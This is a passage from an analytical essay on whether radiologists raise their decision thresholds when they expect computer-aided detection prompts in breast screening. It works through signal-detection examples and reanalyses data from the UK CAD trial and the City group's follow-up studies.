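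Covering less of the image is not necessarily a fault either. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked radiologists' eye movements and concluded that AI support made their search more efficient. With it, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists reading chest X-rays with the software's marks on screen found abnormalities sooner but took longer over the image. In all these studies, the eye movements were at least partly a response to visible output. To find out whether expectation alone reduces searching, researchers have to record eye movements before any marks appear.

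Without such recordings, a reduced search can be mistaken for a raised threshold. Take an observer who detects 84.1% of targets and raises false alarms on 15.9% of non-targets, which gives a d' of 2.0 and a c of 0. Suppose she then fails to look at the critical area in one image out of five and answers "no" to all of those, while judging the others as before. Both rates fall by a fifth, to 67.3% and 12.7%. Her d' drops to about 1.6, but c also rises to about +0.35, even though her threshold for what she does look at has not changed.

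False alarms can distinguish the two changes. If she had reached the same 67.3% hit rate by raising her threshold alone, her false-alarm rate would have fallen to about 6%. Both changes therefore increase specificity, but a raised threshold increases it more for the same number of missed targets. The exact figures assume equal normal curves and that false alarms come from areas she examined.

### Sharing responsibility

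In social psychology, "social loafing" is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen when a person works with a computer. If the software is there to catch targets too, the user may no longer feel fully responsible for finding them. Simply having the software available could have this effect, even if the user doesn't think the software is good. This would help explain how people can distrust a tool and still perform worse with it.

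A user who feels less responsible might search less, or she might search just as thoroughly but feel less uneasy about letting a doubtful case go. The idea of shared responsibility does not predict which. In the second case, shared responsibility could be a cause of an anticipatory shift rather than an alternative to it. It would still differ from waiting for information or making room for extra alarms, because those reasons depend on what the tool does, while a user who had stopped feeling responsible might search carelessly whatever the software was for.

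Comparing screening in the UK and the United States might help test this account. Two people usually read each mammogram in the UK, but only one does in the United States. A British reader already shares responsibility, so if this account is right, adding CAD might affect her effort less than that of an American reader who works alone. Differences in training and recall policy would complicate the comparison. Researchers could test the idea with fewer confounds by making some readers personally answerable for their provisional decisions and leaving others anonymous.

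### Where the predictions differ

All these accounts predict that people will miss more unprompted targets, so this common finding cannot show which one is right. Provisional decisions are more useful because people make them before seeing the tool's output, so a pure reaction to that output cannot affect them. Researchers could also lead people to expect advice and then withhold it. They would have to make clear that the tool had given no result, since participants who saw a blank screen might think it had found nothing and react to that. They would also need to record the decision before announcing the failure, or people might search again.

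The table compares each account's predictions with what the same people would do if they neither had nor expected a tool. More than one account may be true, and the results would then be a mixture of their predictions.

| Measure | Threshold raised in advance | Reaction to output | Complacency | Reduced search before prompts | Shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional decisions | Fewer alarms, with d' about the same | No change | More misses, mainly among people who trust the tool | More misses, with lower d' | More misses, even among people who distrust the tool |
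| Specificity | Rises before prompts appear; false prompts may lower it again | Falls on falsely prompted cases; may rise on unmarked ones | Falls if people accept false prompts unchecked | Rises slightly before prompts appear | No firm prediction |
| Area searched | No change | No change until output appears | Smaller | Smaller | Probably smaller |
| Correctly prompted targets | Prompt restores most of the alarms held back | More found, unless false prompts discredit the true one | More found | Prompt directs attention to areas not yet searched | Found if the person checks the prompt |
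| Unprompted targets | More missed, including some the person noticed | More missed, some after a correct first judgement | More missed through lack of checking | More missed because the person never looked there | More missed, especially by people who are not accountable |
| Expected advice never comes | Fewer correct and false alarms | No change, if people know there was no result | More misses among people who trust the tool | More misses and slightly fewer false alarms | More misses, but fewer if people are accountable |

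## Whether raising the threshold is a mistake

A reader who raises her threshold loses some correct alarms, but the change is not necessarily a mistake. Bornefalk (2006), in *Implications of unchanged detection criteria with CAD as second reader of mammograms*, argued that radiologists who have CAD as a second reader should use a higher threshold on the first look than they would without it. Three years later, the City group listed a raised threshold among the ways computer support can make people miss targets. A small numerical example shows why Bornefalk's advice can be good and what the reader loses by following it.

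### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. As before, evidence follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 for healthy cases and 2 for cancers, each with a standard deviation of 1. A reader working alone with a threshold of 1.0 recalls 84.1% of cancers and 15.9% of healthy women.

She then gets software that marks 80% of cancers and 30% of healthy cases. Among women with cancer, the software is no more likely to mark cases that look suspicious to her than cases that don't, and the same is true among healthy women. She makes a provisional decision before seeing the prompts and never withdraws a recall. A prompt turns a provisional "no recall" into a recall if her evidence exceeds 0.5. Prompts therefore change her decision only when her evidence is between 0.5 and her own threshold.

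If she keeps her threshold at 1.0, that band contains 9.2% of cancers (93.3% minus 84.1%) and 15.0% of healthy cases (30.9% minus 15.9%). The software marks 80% of those cancers and 30% of those healthy cases, so her final rates are:

Sensitivity = 84.1% + (0.80 × 9.2%) = 91.5%

False-alarm rate = 15.9% + (0.30 × 15.0%) = 20.4%

She finds more cancers, but she also recalls over a quarter more healthy women. Suppose the service can't cope with that, and she wants to bring the false-alarm rate back to 15.9%. The 30% of healthy women who have a false prompt are recalled whenever her evidence exceeds 0.5, which happens in 30.9% of cases, and her own threshold makes no difference to them. She can cut recalls only among the 70% without a prompt:

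(0.30 × 30.9%) + (0.70 × recall rate without a prompt) = 15.9%

The recall rate without a prompt must therefore fall to about 9.4%, which requires a threshold of about 1.31. At that threshold she recalls 75.4% of the cancers that have no prompt, and still recalls 93.3% of those that have one:

Sensitivity = (0.80 × 93.3%) + (0.20 × 75.4%) = 89.7%

She finds 89.7% of cancers, up from 84.1% when she works alone, without recalling more healthy women. But among the cancers that the software misses, she finds 75.4%, down from 84.1%.

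### The case for a higher threshold

Bornefalk used Bayesian decision theory, which chooses the action with the lowest expected cost given what is known. He treated the radiologist's judgement as a hidden quantity that she compares with a threshold, assigned costs to missed cancers and false positives, and looked for the pair of thresholds, one for the radiologist and one for the software, that minimized the total cost. He reports that "under very general circumstances" the radiologist and the software perform better in sequence if the radiologist's threshold is higher than it would be without CAD.

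The reason is that the lack of a prompt is itself evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for a person who sees an alert, or sees that there is none, before deciding. They express the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more likely the evidence at the threshold is to come from a target than from a non-target. In breast screening, the best values are:

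β with a prompt = β alone × (share of healthy cases marked ÷ share of cancers marked)

β without a prompt = β alone × (share of healthy cases unmarked ÷ share of cancers unmarked)

In the worked example, the reader's unaided threshold of 1.0 is where the two curves cross, so her β when working alone is 1. It should fall to 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 0.375, with a prompt and rise to 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5, without one. These values correspond to thresholds of about 0.51 and 1.63 on the original scale of evidence. The example's rule for prompted cases is therefore almost ideal, but she should be much stricter about unprompted cases than when working alone.

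Meyer and Kuchar's user adjusts after seeing the aid's output, so the formula alone is not a reason to shift the threshold beforehand, but the rules of second-reader CAD are. Because the reader must not withdraw a recall, she can apply the stricter threshold to unprompted cases only by applying it to every case before the prompts appear. This does not change her final decisions on prompted cases, because she will reconsider those at 0.5. She would recall exactly the same women if she kept her threshold at 1.0 and then broke the rule by cancelling recalls on unprompted cases with evidence below 1.63.

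The table shows her results at several provisional thresholds. A reader who chooses 1.0 when working alone is implicitly giving equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the last column adds the two together as a measure of how well she does by her own standards. (With cancer in 0.3% of cases, equal weight means that she would accept about 330 false recalls to avoid one missed cancer.)

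| Provisional threshold | Cancers recalled | Unprompted cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | Miss rate plus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, no software | 84.1% | – | 15.9% | 31.7 |
| 1.0 | 91.5% | 84.1% | 20.4% | 28.9 |
| 1.31 | 89.7% | 75.4% | 15.9% | 26.1 |
| 1.63 | 87.6% | 64.6% | 12.9% | 25.3 |
| 2.07 | 84.1% | 47.4% | 10.6% | 26.5 |
| 2.5 | 80.8% | 30.9% | 9.7% | 28.9 |

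By this measure the software helps even if she keeps her old threshold, but it helps more if she raises it. At a threshold of 1.63, she finds more cancers than she did alone and recalls fewer healthy women. She recalls less than two-thirds of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked.

Bornefalk estimated the size of the benefit by fitting his model to a prospective study of CAD in 12,860 women. He calculated that a stricter first look could have reduced recalls for masses by 15%, while missing about 1.5% of the cancers that the readers would otherwise have found. For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, the figures were 7% and 0.2%. These comparisons are with readers who use CAD at their old threshold, not with readers who have no CAD. The figures are estimates from a model, since nobody asked the radiologists to change their thresholds, and Bornefalk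 says they should be interpreted qualitatively first and foremost. His doctoral thesis, *Computer-aided detection and novel mammography imaging techniques*, is a little more cautious, concluding that adding CAD without altering the radiologist's criterion "might very well" give suboptimal results.

The Bayesian argument supports the reader who waits for more information better than it supports the one who tries to keep her alarm rate steady. In the worked example, restoring the old false-alarm rate takes her about halfway from 1.0 to the best threshold, but with different software it could take her much less far. If a better product still marked 80% of cancers but only 5% of healthy cases, it would leave few cancers and nearly all healthy cases unmarked, so the best threshold for unprompted cases would rise to 1.78. But the product would add so few false alarms that a reader guided only by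 her alarm rate would move just to 1.03.

Restoring the old rate is also a poor goal because she may have been recalling too few women when she worked alone. If so, the extra recalls that come with CAD may correct the problem, and a higher threshold would undo the correction.

### Setting the tool and the reader together

The idea that a person's best threshold and a machine's depend on each other is older than CAD. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse people who work alongside an automatic alarm in places such as flight decks, power plant control rooms and automated factories. Gadala and colleagues cite them for the point that an alerting tool is only as useful as its effect on the user's final decision. Choosing the tool's threshold as if the tool decided alone can therefore make the final decisions worse. Their example is a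 smoke alarm that goes off at the faintest trace of smoke. On its own it misses almost nothing, but people may learn to ignore it and end up less safe than with a less sensitive alarm.

The worked example shows the same dependence even when the reader never ignores a prompt. Suppose the designers make the software stricter without making it any better at telling cancers from healthy cases, so that it marks 53% of cancers and 10% of healthy cases instead of 80% and 30%. If a reader keeps her threshold at 1.0, her combined error falls slightly, from 28.9 to 28.3. If she always moves to the best threshold, which is now 1.33, her combined error rises from 25.3 to 26.6. The differences are small, but the designers cannot tell which setting is better without knowing how readers will respond.

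Forecasts of how AI will perform in screening often leave out this response. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) considered software that removes apparently healthy cases so that radiologists never read them. Using images from Emory University, they calculated that one setting of this software would lower sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7% and raise specificity from 76.8% to 88.2%. The calculation assumes that radiologists keep the same threshold, which Mastrianni and colleagues call unlikely because radiologists change their thresholds when the prevalence of disease changes. Removing mostly healthy cases makes cancer more common among those that remain, so radiologists might lower their thresholds and recover some of the lost sensitivity.

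### A shift of the wrong size

A reader who overcompensates recalls too few of the unprompted cases. In the worked example, each increase in her threshold beyond 1.63 adds more harm from missed cancers than it removes from false alarms, using the weights she gave to each when she worked alone. At about 2.07 she finds no more cancers than she did without the software, and at 2.5 she finds fewer.

She has to overshoot a long way before that happens, but only because she uses the prompts so well. If she raises her threshold to 1.31 and treats a prompt only as a reason to return to her old standard of 1.0, her overall sensitivity is 82.4%, lower than it was without the software. She also recalls only 11.4% of healthy women, well below her old rate. This is close to what the City group feared, because the prompts restore only alarms she would have raised anyway, and she misses the unprompted cancers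 that fall between the two thresholds.

A poor tool leaves even less room for error. If the software marked 30% of cancers and 30% of healthy cases, its prompts would carry no information and she should ignore them. If she trusted it, moved her threshold to 1.31 and accepted its prompts as before, she would find 80.8% of cancers at her old false-alarm rate, compared with 84.1% when reading alone. Meyer and Kuchar reach a similar conclusion about weak aids. If a person with a d' of 1 makes the best possible use of an independent aid with a d' of 0.5, the combined d' rises only to about 1.08, and giving the aid too much weight can lower the combined d' below 1.

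It therefore matters how well people judge the size of the shift, and laboratory results are mixed. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people changed their thresholds in the right direction when they received a cue, but usually by less than they should have, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". When the cues were useless, participants adjusted too much and kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. Overcompensation thus seems most likely with the tools that deserve the least adjustment. But these experiments mainly concern what people do after a cue appears, and a person who is only expecting one may behave differently.

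People do no better when they can set the tool's threshold themselves. Gadala and colleagues cite one study in which users generally moved the threshold in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and another in which they moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

Clinical experience will not easily correct the size of the shift. In the worked example, a reader who examines 5,000 mammograms in a year sees about 15 cancers, and the software leaves about 3 unmarked. If she wrongly dismisses one of those 3, she may not find out for a long time, if ever. She sees about 1,500 false prompts in the same year. She can therefore quickly learn how much extra work the software makes, but she can learn very little about how often it misses a cancer, which is what she most needs to know to set her threshold.

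What she learns can also become outdated. Suppose she uses the ideal threshold of 1.63, and then a change in the software or the X-ray equipment reduces the share of cancers the software marks from 80% to 60%, while the false prompts stay the same. Her sensitivity drops to 81.8%, below what she achieved alone. With a threshold of 1.0, it would have been 89.6%. The higher threshold gives better results while the software works as expected, but it also makes her more dependent on the software.

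### When the software and the reader miss the same cancers

We have assumed so far that the software is just as likely to mark a cancer that looks doubtful to the reader as one that looks obvious. In practice, the software and the reader work from the same image, and both may miss a faint or unusual cancer.

At a threshold of 1.31, the reader relies on prompts to recover cancers with evidence between 0.5 and 1.31, which are about 18% of all cancers. She would have recalled about half of those on her own, because their evidence is above her old threshold of 1.0. The software must therefore mark at least 49% of the cancers in this band for her to find as many as she did alone. If it marks 80% of them, as in the original example, she finds considerably more cancers than she did alone.

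Suppose instead that the software still marks 80% of cancers overall, but only 40% of those with evidence below 1.31, making up the difference on the more obvious ones. With the same threshold of 1.31, her sensitivity is now about 82.5%, less than the 84.1% she achieved alone, and she recalls as many healthy women as before. If she had kept her threshold at 1.0, the same software would have raised her sensitivity to 87.8%. Of the cancers the software misses, she recalls only 26% with the new threshold, but would have recalled 52% with the old one. She could not predict this from the software's advertised sensitivity, which is 80% in both versions of the example.

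Mastrianni and colleagues prove a more general result about correlated errors. They consider a "believe the positive" arrangement, in which a woman counts as positive if either the AI or the radiologist flags her. CAD is less extreme, because the reader can dismiss a prompt, but there too the software can only add recalls. Under "believe the positive", the more the two agree about women with cancer, the worse they perform together, because each finds fewer of the cancers the other misses. Agreement about healthy women improves their joint performance, because more of their false alarms fall on the same women and they recall fewer women in total. The result holds for several standard ways of modelling the correlation.

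The ideal aid for a radiologist would therefore find the cancers the radiologist misses and make the same false alarms. In the Emory images, the correlation between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's scores was 0.40 for cancers and only 0.09 for healthy cases, although Mastrianni and colleagues describe these as rough measures. Meyer and Kuchar also assume independence when they calculate how much an aid can help, and they warn that this probably makes their estimates too high.

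### Who gains and who loses

Even a perfectly judged shift helps some women and harms others. In the original example, the reader working alone would miss 159 of 1,000 women with cancer. With the software and a threshold of 1.31, she misses 103. The number missed drops from 127 to 53 among the 800 women whose cancers the software marks, but rises from 32 to 49 among the other 200, some of whom she would have recalled without the software.

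Women with cancer benefit only from the prompts. Raising the threshold helps none of them and harms only those whose cancers have no prompt. It helps only healthy women without a prompt, whose chance of a needless recall drops from 15.9% to 9.4%. For healthy women with a false prompt, that chance is 30.9%, almost twice what it would be if the reader worked alone. The overall false-alarm rate is the same as before, but more of the false alarms now occur among women with false prompts.

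If chance alone decides which cancers the software marks, this may not be very troubling. A woman who comes for screening does not know whether she has cancer or whether the software would mark it. With the reader's threshold at 1.31, any cancer she has is more likely to be found than with an unaided reader, and her chance of a false recall is the same. At 1.63, a cancer is still more likely to be found than with an unaided reader, and a false recall is less likely. She could reasonably choose such a service, even though she might be one of the women it harms.

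The argument is weaker if the software regularly misses one kind of cancer or does worse on one kind of breast. Women in that group could then face a higher risk from the start, and gains for other women would not compensate them. A calculation that minimises the total harm from errors ignores this because it counts every missed cancer equally, whoever has it. When the City group reanalysed their trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD had reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, which earlier comparisons of averages had not shown.

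Bornefalk's separate estimates for masses and microcalcifications also suggest that a single shift for all cases would be too crude. He estimated that each 1% of sensitivity lost would reduce recalls by 10% for masses and 35% for microcalcifications. By those figures, a reader who became equally strict about both would miss more cancers than necessary for the false recalls she avoided. She would do better to be stricter mainly where the software is good at finding the cancers she might miss, so she would need to know how it performs on each kind of abnormality.

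## Does the threshold move? Evidence from breast screening

Much of the evidence on how CAD affects readers' thresholds comes from one British trial and the studies that grew out of it. The organisers wanted to know whether the software could make less qualified readers good enough to replace a radiologist as second reader. They were not studying thresholds, and they recorded readers' decisions only after the readers had seen the prompts.

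### The UK trial

In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) tested the R2 ImageChecker software with 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians). Each read 180 cases both with and without the software, in an order randomised per reader. Sixty of the women had cancer, which routine screening had caught in 40 and missed in 20. The software made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

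A second experiment used a set of cases that favoured the software. The 120 cases included 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the software marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% without CAD to 81% with it, and specificity rose from 86% to 87%, but neither change was quite significant. Calculated from these averages, c fell from 0.15 to 0.12 and d' rose from 1.85 to 2.00. If the improvement was real, readers got slightly better at telling cancers from healthy cases and their final threshold hardly moved.

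The City group obtained the raw data from the main trial. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, sorted the readings by whether the software had been right about each case. The table adds up their counts. (In their own table, the cancer figures with and without CAD appear to have changed places, judging by the error rates they give elsewhere, and the sums here correct for that.)

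| Type of case | Readings in each condition | Recalls without CAD | Recalls with CAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | about 2,245 | 1,932 | 1,966 | +34 |
| Cancer, missed by the software | about 749 | 321 | 304 | −17 |
| Healthy, with a false prompt | 4,943 | 936 | 987 | +51 |
| Healthy, no prompt | 1,050 | 163 | 102 | −61 |
| All cases | 8,987 | 3,352 | 3,359 | +7 |

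The overall alarm rate barely changed, with only seven extra recalls in nearly 9,000 readings. Recalls rose by 85 where the software had marked the cancer or falsely marked a healthy woman, and fell by 78 on the other cases, a pattern consistent with homeostasis.

But readers would also produce these figures if they made their usual provisional decisions and then treated the prompts as diagnostic advice, becoming more suspicious of marked cases and less suspicious of unmarked ones. Observers saw some readers in the trial do this. The drop in recalls of unmarked healthy women is the only change in the table that is significant on its own. Readers also had little reason to keep to their usual recall rate, since they were recalling 37% of cases in a test where no clinic had to deal with the consequences.

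Readers were told to examine the films as usual before consulting the prompts. However, the prompts were already on the printed sheet where readers marked their findings, and nobody recorded a provisional decision. The trial therefore cannot show whether readers were holding back alarms before they looked at the prompts.

Individual readers were inconsistent even though the total stayed steady. In the 2005 counts, a reader's two decisions on the same case differed in 1,505 of 8,974 pairs, or about 17%. On cancers that the software marked correctly, 147 reversals with CAD were for the better and 113 for the worse. On cancers that it missed, 73 were for the better and 89 for the worse. The software had a modest effect compared with the readers' ordinary inconsistency.

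*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) also covers the doubtful cases at the centre of the conjecture. Readers could answer "recall", "no recall" or either of two less certain options in between. On healthy cases about which they had been unsure when working alone, the same readers tended to move towards "no recall" with CAD. The City group found no such systematic change for cancers.

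This would be expected if readers let doubtful cases go while waiting for prompts, or if they found the lack of a prompt reassuring. Some of it may also be an artefact of how the researchers picked the cases. Most healthy women get a clear "no recall", so a reader who was unusually doubtful about one on the first reading would tend to give a more typical answer on a second. A fairer test would also take the cases that were doubtful with CAD and see how much readers' answers changed without it.

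### Readers and software miss the same cancers

A raised threshold does more harm when the software fails to mark the cancers that make a reader hesitate, as often happened in the UK trial. Readers working without CAD missed 14% of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57% of those it missed. The readers' and software's errors overlapped much less on healthy cases, where readers falsely recalled 18.9% of the women whom the software had falsely marked and 15.5% of the others. The ideal aid described earlier would show nearly the opposite pattern.

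Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, divided the 60 cancers by how many readers had missed them unaided. The software marked 37 of the 45 that fewer than half of the readers had missed, but only 4 of the 15 that at least half had missed. (Another table in the paper puts the total correctly marked at 45 instead of 41.) In the earlier worked example, a reader who raised her threshold to 1.31 needed the software to mark about half of the doubtful cancers to find as many as she had alone. The software marked well below half of the 15 difficult cancers, although these do not correspond exactly to the doubtful ones in the example.

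Even so, CAD could have helped readers much more than it did. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that if readers had recalled every cancer CAD correctly marked, and lost none of those they had found without it, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. With CAD it was 24.2%. In 279 readings, CAD marked the cancer but the reader did not recall the woman. Waiting for prompts cannot explain those misses unless readers often ignored or dismissed the prompts they had been waiting for.

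### A set of cases that the software mostly missed

The City group needed more cancers that the software had missed than the trial contained, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, marking the wrong place in 11 and nothing in the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD. Their average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% when all the trial's readers had used CAD earlier.

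The group had not planned a comparison with unaided readers, but to find out whether the cases were simply hard, they asked 19 other readers to go through the same set without CAD. These readers had an average sensitivity of 68%, significantly higher than the 52% with CAD. Average specificity was 90% with CAD and 86% without, a difference that was not significant.

The next table groups the results by what the software had marked. Its last column gives the rise in threshold, in standard deviations, that would produce each difference, assuming normal curves.

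| Type of case | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Equivalent rise in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Cancer, only the wrong place marked | 11 | 53% | 66% | 0.34 |
| Cancer, no prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% | 0.71 |
| Healthy, with a false prompt | 12 | 8% | 13% | 0.28 |
| Healthy, no prompts | 18 | 6% | 12% | 0.38 |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row. The results look like a general reluctance to recall, of roughly 0.3 or 0.4 of a standard deviation, and about twice that for cancers with no prompts. If readers had only been reacting to what the software showed, they should have recalled more of the correctly marked cancers and more of the healthy women with false prompts. The larger fall for unprompted cancers could be because readers also took a sheet with no prompts as reassurance. However, the differences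 for correctly marked cancers and falsely marked healthy women were not significant, so the regular pattern in the last column may be partly due to chance.

According to these figures, the alarm rate was not constant, since readers recalled about 40% of the cases without CAD and 30% with it. The drop could still fit the conjecture. The software had left between 7 and 13 cases without prompts in each of the trial's sets of 60, but it left 27 in the new set. If readers had learned in the trial to expect prompts on nearly every case, and held back some recalls because of this, they would recall too few cases when many of those prompts did not appear.

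### Threshold or discriminability?

The reported averages give a c of about 0.62 with CAD and 0.31 without, and a d' of about 1.33 with CAD and 1.55 without. The higher c with CAD fits a raised threshold. The lower d' suggests that something else happened too, perhaps that readers searched less thoroughly or that the software's errors confused them.

The second of these conclusions is less secure than the first. The reported specificities do not match the breakdown by type of case, which implies about 93% with CAD and 88% without. Some of the cancers may also not belong in the analysis. Six of the most experienced unaided readers later reviewed the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and from their judgements Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the 30 were probably not visible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without, and the difference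 was still significant. For the remaining cancers with no prompts, sensitivity was 33% with CAD and 54% without.

| Figures used | c with CAD | c without CAD | d' with CAD | d' without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers, reported specificity | 0.62 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| All 30 cancers, specificity from breakdown | 0.72 | 0.34 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| 24 cancers, reported specificity | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
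| 24 cancers, specificity from breakdown | 0.61 | 0.27 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Whichever figures one uses, c is higher with CAD by about 0.3 or 0.4. The fall in d' ranges from 0.22 to nothing.

The choice between a raised threshold and a reduced search depends on the same discrepancy, a gap of three percentage points in a table from 2004. If the unaided readers' sensitivity had dropped from 68% to 52% only because they failed to look at the critical area in some cases, their false-alarm rate would have fallen from the reported 14% to about 10.7%. If they had only raised their threshold, it would have fallen to about 6.7%. The reported rate with CAD is 10%, which favours the reduced search. But in the breakdown, false alarms fall from 12.4% to 6.8%. A reduced search would have lowered them to 9.5% and a raised threshold to 5.8%, so the breakdown favours the raised threshold.

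The averages are only a rough guide, because individual sensitivities ranged from 27% to 70% with CAD and from 50% to 87% without it. The cancers also probably varied more than the healthy cases, since some were obvious and others barely visible. If so, raising the threshold alone would increase the calculated d', and an unchanged d' would mean that discriminability had fallen somewhat.

By subtraction, unaided readers recalled roughly 45% of the six "invisible" cancers, against about 12% of the healthy women, while readers with CAD recalled roughly 20% of these cancers. Some of the cancers may have been visible after all, or the images may have made readers uneasy, since the experienced readers rated nearly all six as dense, hard to classify and technically poor. Unaided readers may have recalled such women to be safe, while readers with CAD may have felt able to rely on the software instead.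 That would support the conjecture, but it rests on six cases and rounded percentages.

### Two different groups of readers

The main weakness of the comparison is that different people read the cases with and without CAD. The City group could not assign readers at random because they thought of the unaided study only after seeing the results of the first. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but the CAD group had twelve radiologists and one breast clinician, while the unaided group had six of each. All the CAD readers had taken part in the trial, compared with 11 of the 19 others. If the CAD group happened to be stricter, they would have recalled fewer women in every category, as the breakdown shows they did. In the trial, the same people read with and without CAD, and c was about 0.1 in both conditions.

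Strictness alone would not explain why the gap was widest for cancers with no prompts, and other researchers have found a similar pattern using the same readers in both conditions. Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter describes a study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without CAD. With CAD, they found more of the visible cancers that had prompts and fewer of those that did not. They also recalled fewer healthy women. The software evidently can make the same reader miss cancers that it fails to mark, though this could happen as easily after she sees the prompts as before.

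When the City group designed the first study, they worried that readers who noticed how badly the software was doing might compensate by changing their thresholds and the way they used the prompts. So they told readers nothing about it. They kept the number of cases, the share of healthy cases with false prompts and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the trial, and included only a few more cancers. The deception seems to have worked on some readers. Only ten returned the final questionnaire, but four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

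This secrecy was reasonable, but it meant that readers expected a sensitive tool and got a poor one, which is the situation in which a raised threshold does most damage. The results therefore don't reliably show how many cancers readers would miss in a clinic where the software performed as they expected. Alberdi and colleagues gathered from conversations with readers that readers may adjust to the proportion of cancers they expect the software to miss. To test that, researchers would have to tell some readers that the tool was good and others that it was poor, and show both groups the same prompts.

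### What readers marked

A decision to recall does not show what worried the reader. In *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), the City group and a radiologist from the original trial went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked suspicious areas and rated each from 1 to 5. They entered the forms for 59 of the cancers into a database and focused on the 45 that at least one reader had failed to recall. These contained 82 signs of cancer, and the software had correctly prompted 48 of them.

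With CAD, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to mark a correctly prompted sign and 4.7 points less likely to mark one of the others. They were also 2.0 points more likely to rate a correctly prompted sign as suspicious enough for recall, and 3.7 points less likely to rate one of the others that way. All four changes were significant, but the gains and losses cancelled out over the whole set of signs. The effects were small, and smaller than expected from the 2004 comparison.

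Readers marked the suspicious area less often, and marks fell by slightly more than suspicious ratings did. This seems more like overlooking the area than raising a threshold, because a reader who had raised her threshold would still have seen the area and might have marked it with a lower rating. But readers were told to mark only what seemed to indicate cancer or need further investigation, so a reader who noticed an area and dismissed it may not have marked it. Alberdi and colleagues mention an instinctive change of threshold, over-reliance, and the mental effort of dealing with prompts as possible explanations for the trial's results.

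Prompts on harmless areas had a larger effect. When readers could see a false prompt, they were 12.3 points more likely to mark the area and 4.9 points more likely to rate it suspicious. Readers were clearly responding to the output, using it to judge areas as well as to notice them. When Eugenio Alberdi told a conference in Barcelona that the software was not meant for judging areas, a radiologist who used CAD regularly replied, "That is exactly what CAD is for," according to AuntMinnieEurope.

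The forms also show that an unchanged total can hide changes in individual readings. In 196 readings without CAD, the reader recalled a woman with cancer without having rated any real sign of it as suspicious. The number with CAD was also 196, but in only 78 of these had the same reader also made this mistake about the same woman without CAD.

### Do the best readers lose most?

If the conjecture is right, expecting prompts could hurt skilled readers most. Povyakalo and colleagues measured each trial reader's skill as the share of cancers she recalled without CAD minus the share of healthy women she recalled. They then estimated how the effect of CAD varied with the reader's skill and how hard the cancer was to detect.

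Without CAD, the six most skilled readers recalled about 40% of the 15 difficult cancers, and the other 44 readers recalled 29%. With CAD, the six readers' sensitivity on these cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), which eliminated their advantage. The other 44 readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose slightly with CAD, by 1.6 points.

This result fits the conjecture well, but the evidence is weak. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 readings, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 decisions. The researchers chose where to divide skilled readers from the rest, and difficult cancers from easy ones, after looking at a plot of the effect, and they call the analysis exploratory. Taylor and colleagues had found no evidence in the same data that CAD affected more and less skilled readers differently.

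Regression to the mean is also a risk. Readers who score highest in one test have usually had some luck and tend to do less well in the next. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this influenced their results much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But a p-value of 0.08 with only 50 readers is weak evidence against a correlation. The 2008 analysis handled the problem better by measuring skill over both conditions together. It too found that CAD made the best 10–20% of readers worse at judging signs of moderate difficulty.

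The 2008 result is awkward for the conjecture because it concerns signs that the software had prompted correctly. A skilled reader who passed over a doubtful area while she waited for a prompt would have received one. Alberdi and colleagues suggest instead that prompts may distract the best readers, or that these readers see so many false prompts that they become less suspicious of a marginal area when it has one. Either effect would be a reaction to the software's output. According to AuntMinnieEurope's account of the Barcelona talk, better readers were also less likely to change their answers because of incorrect marks. Perhaps they habitually dismiss prompts, which helps them ignore false ones but also leads them to dismiss some correct ones.

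So no single account explains all the trial data. Skilled readers did worse on difficult cancers, most of which the software missed. They could have raised their threshold in advance or trusted the absence of a prompt. They also did worse on signs that the software correctly prompted, which waiting for a prompt cannot explain. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence in the trial or later studies that readers paid less attention to cases without prompts, although nobody had measured where the readers looked.

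### Recall rates in practice

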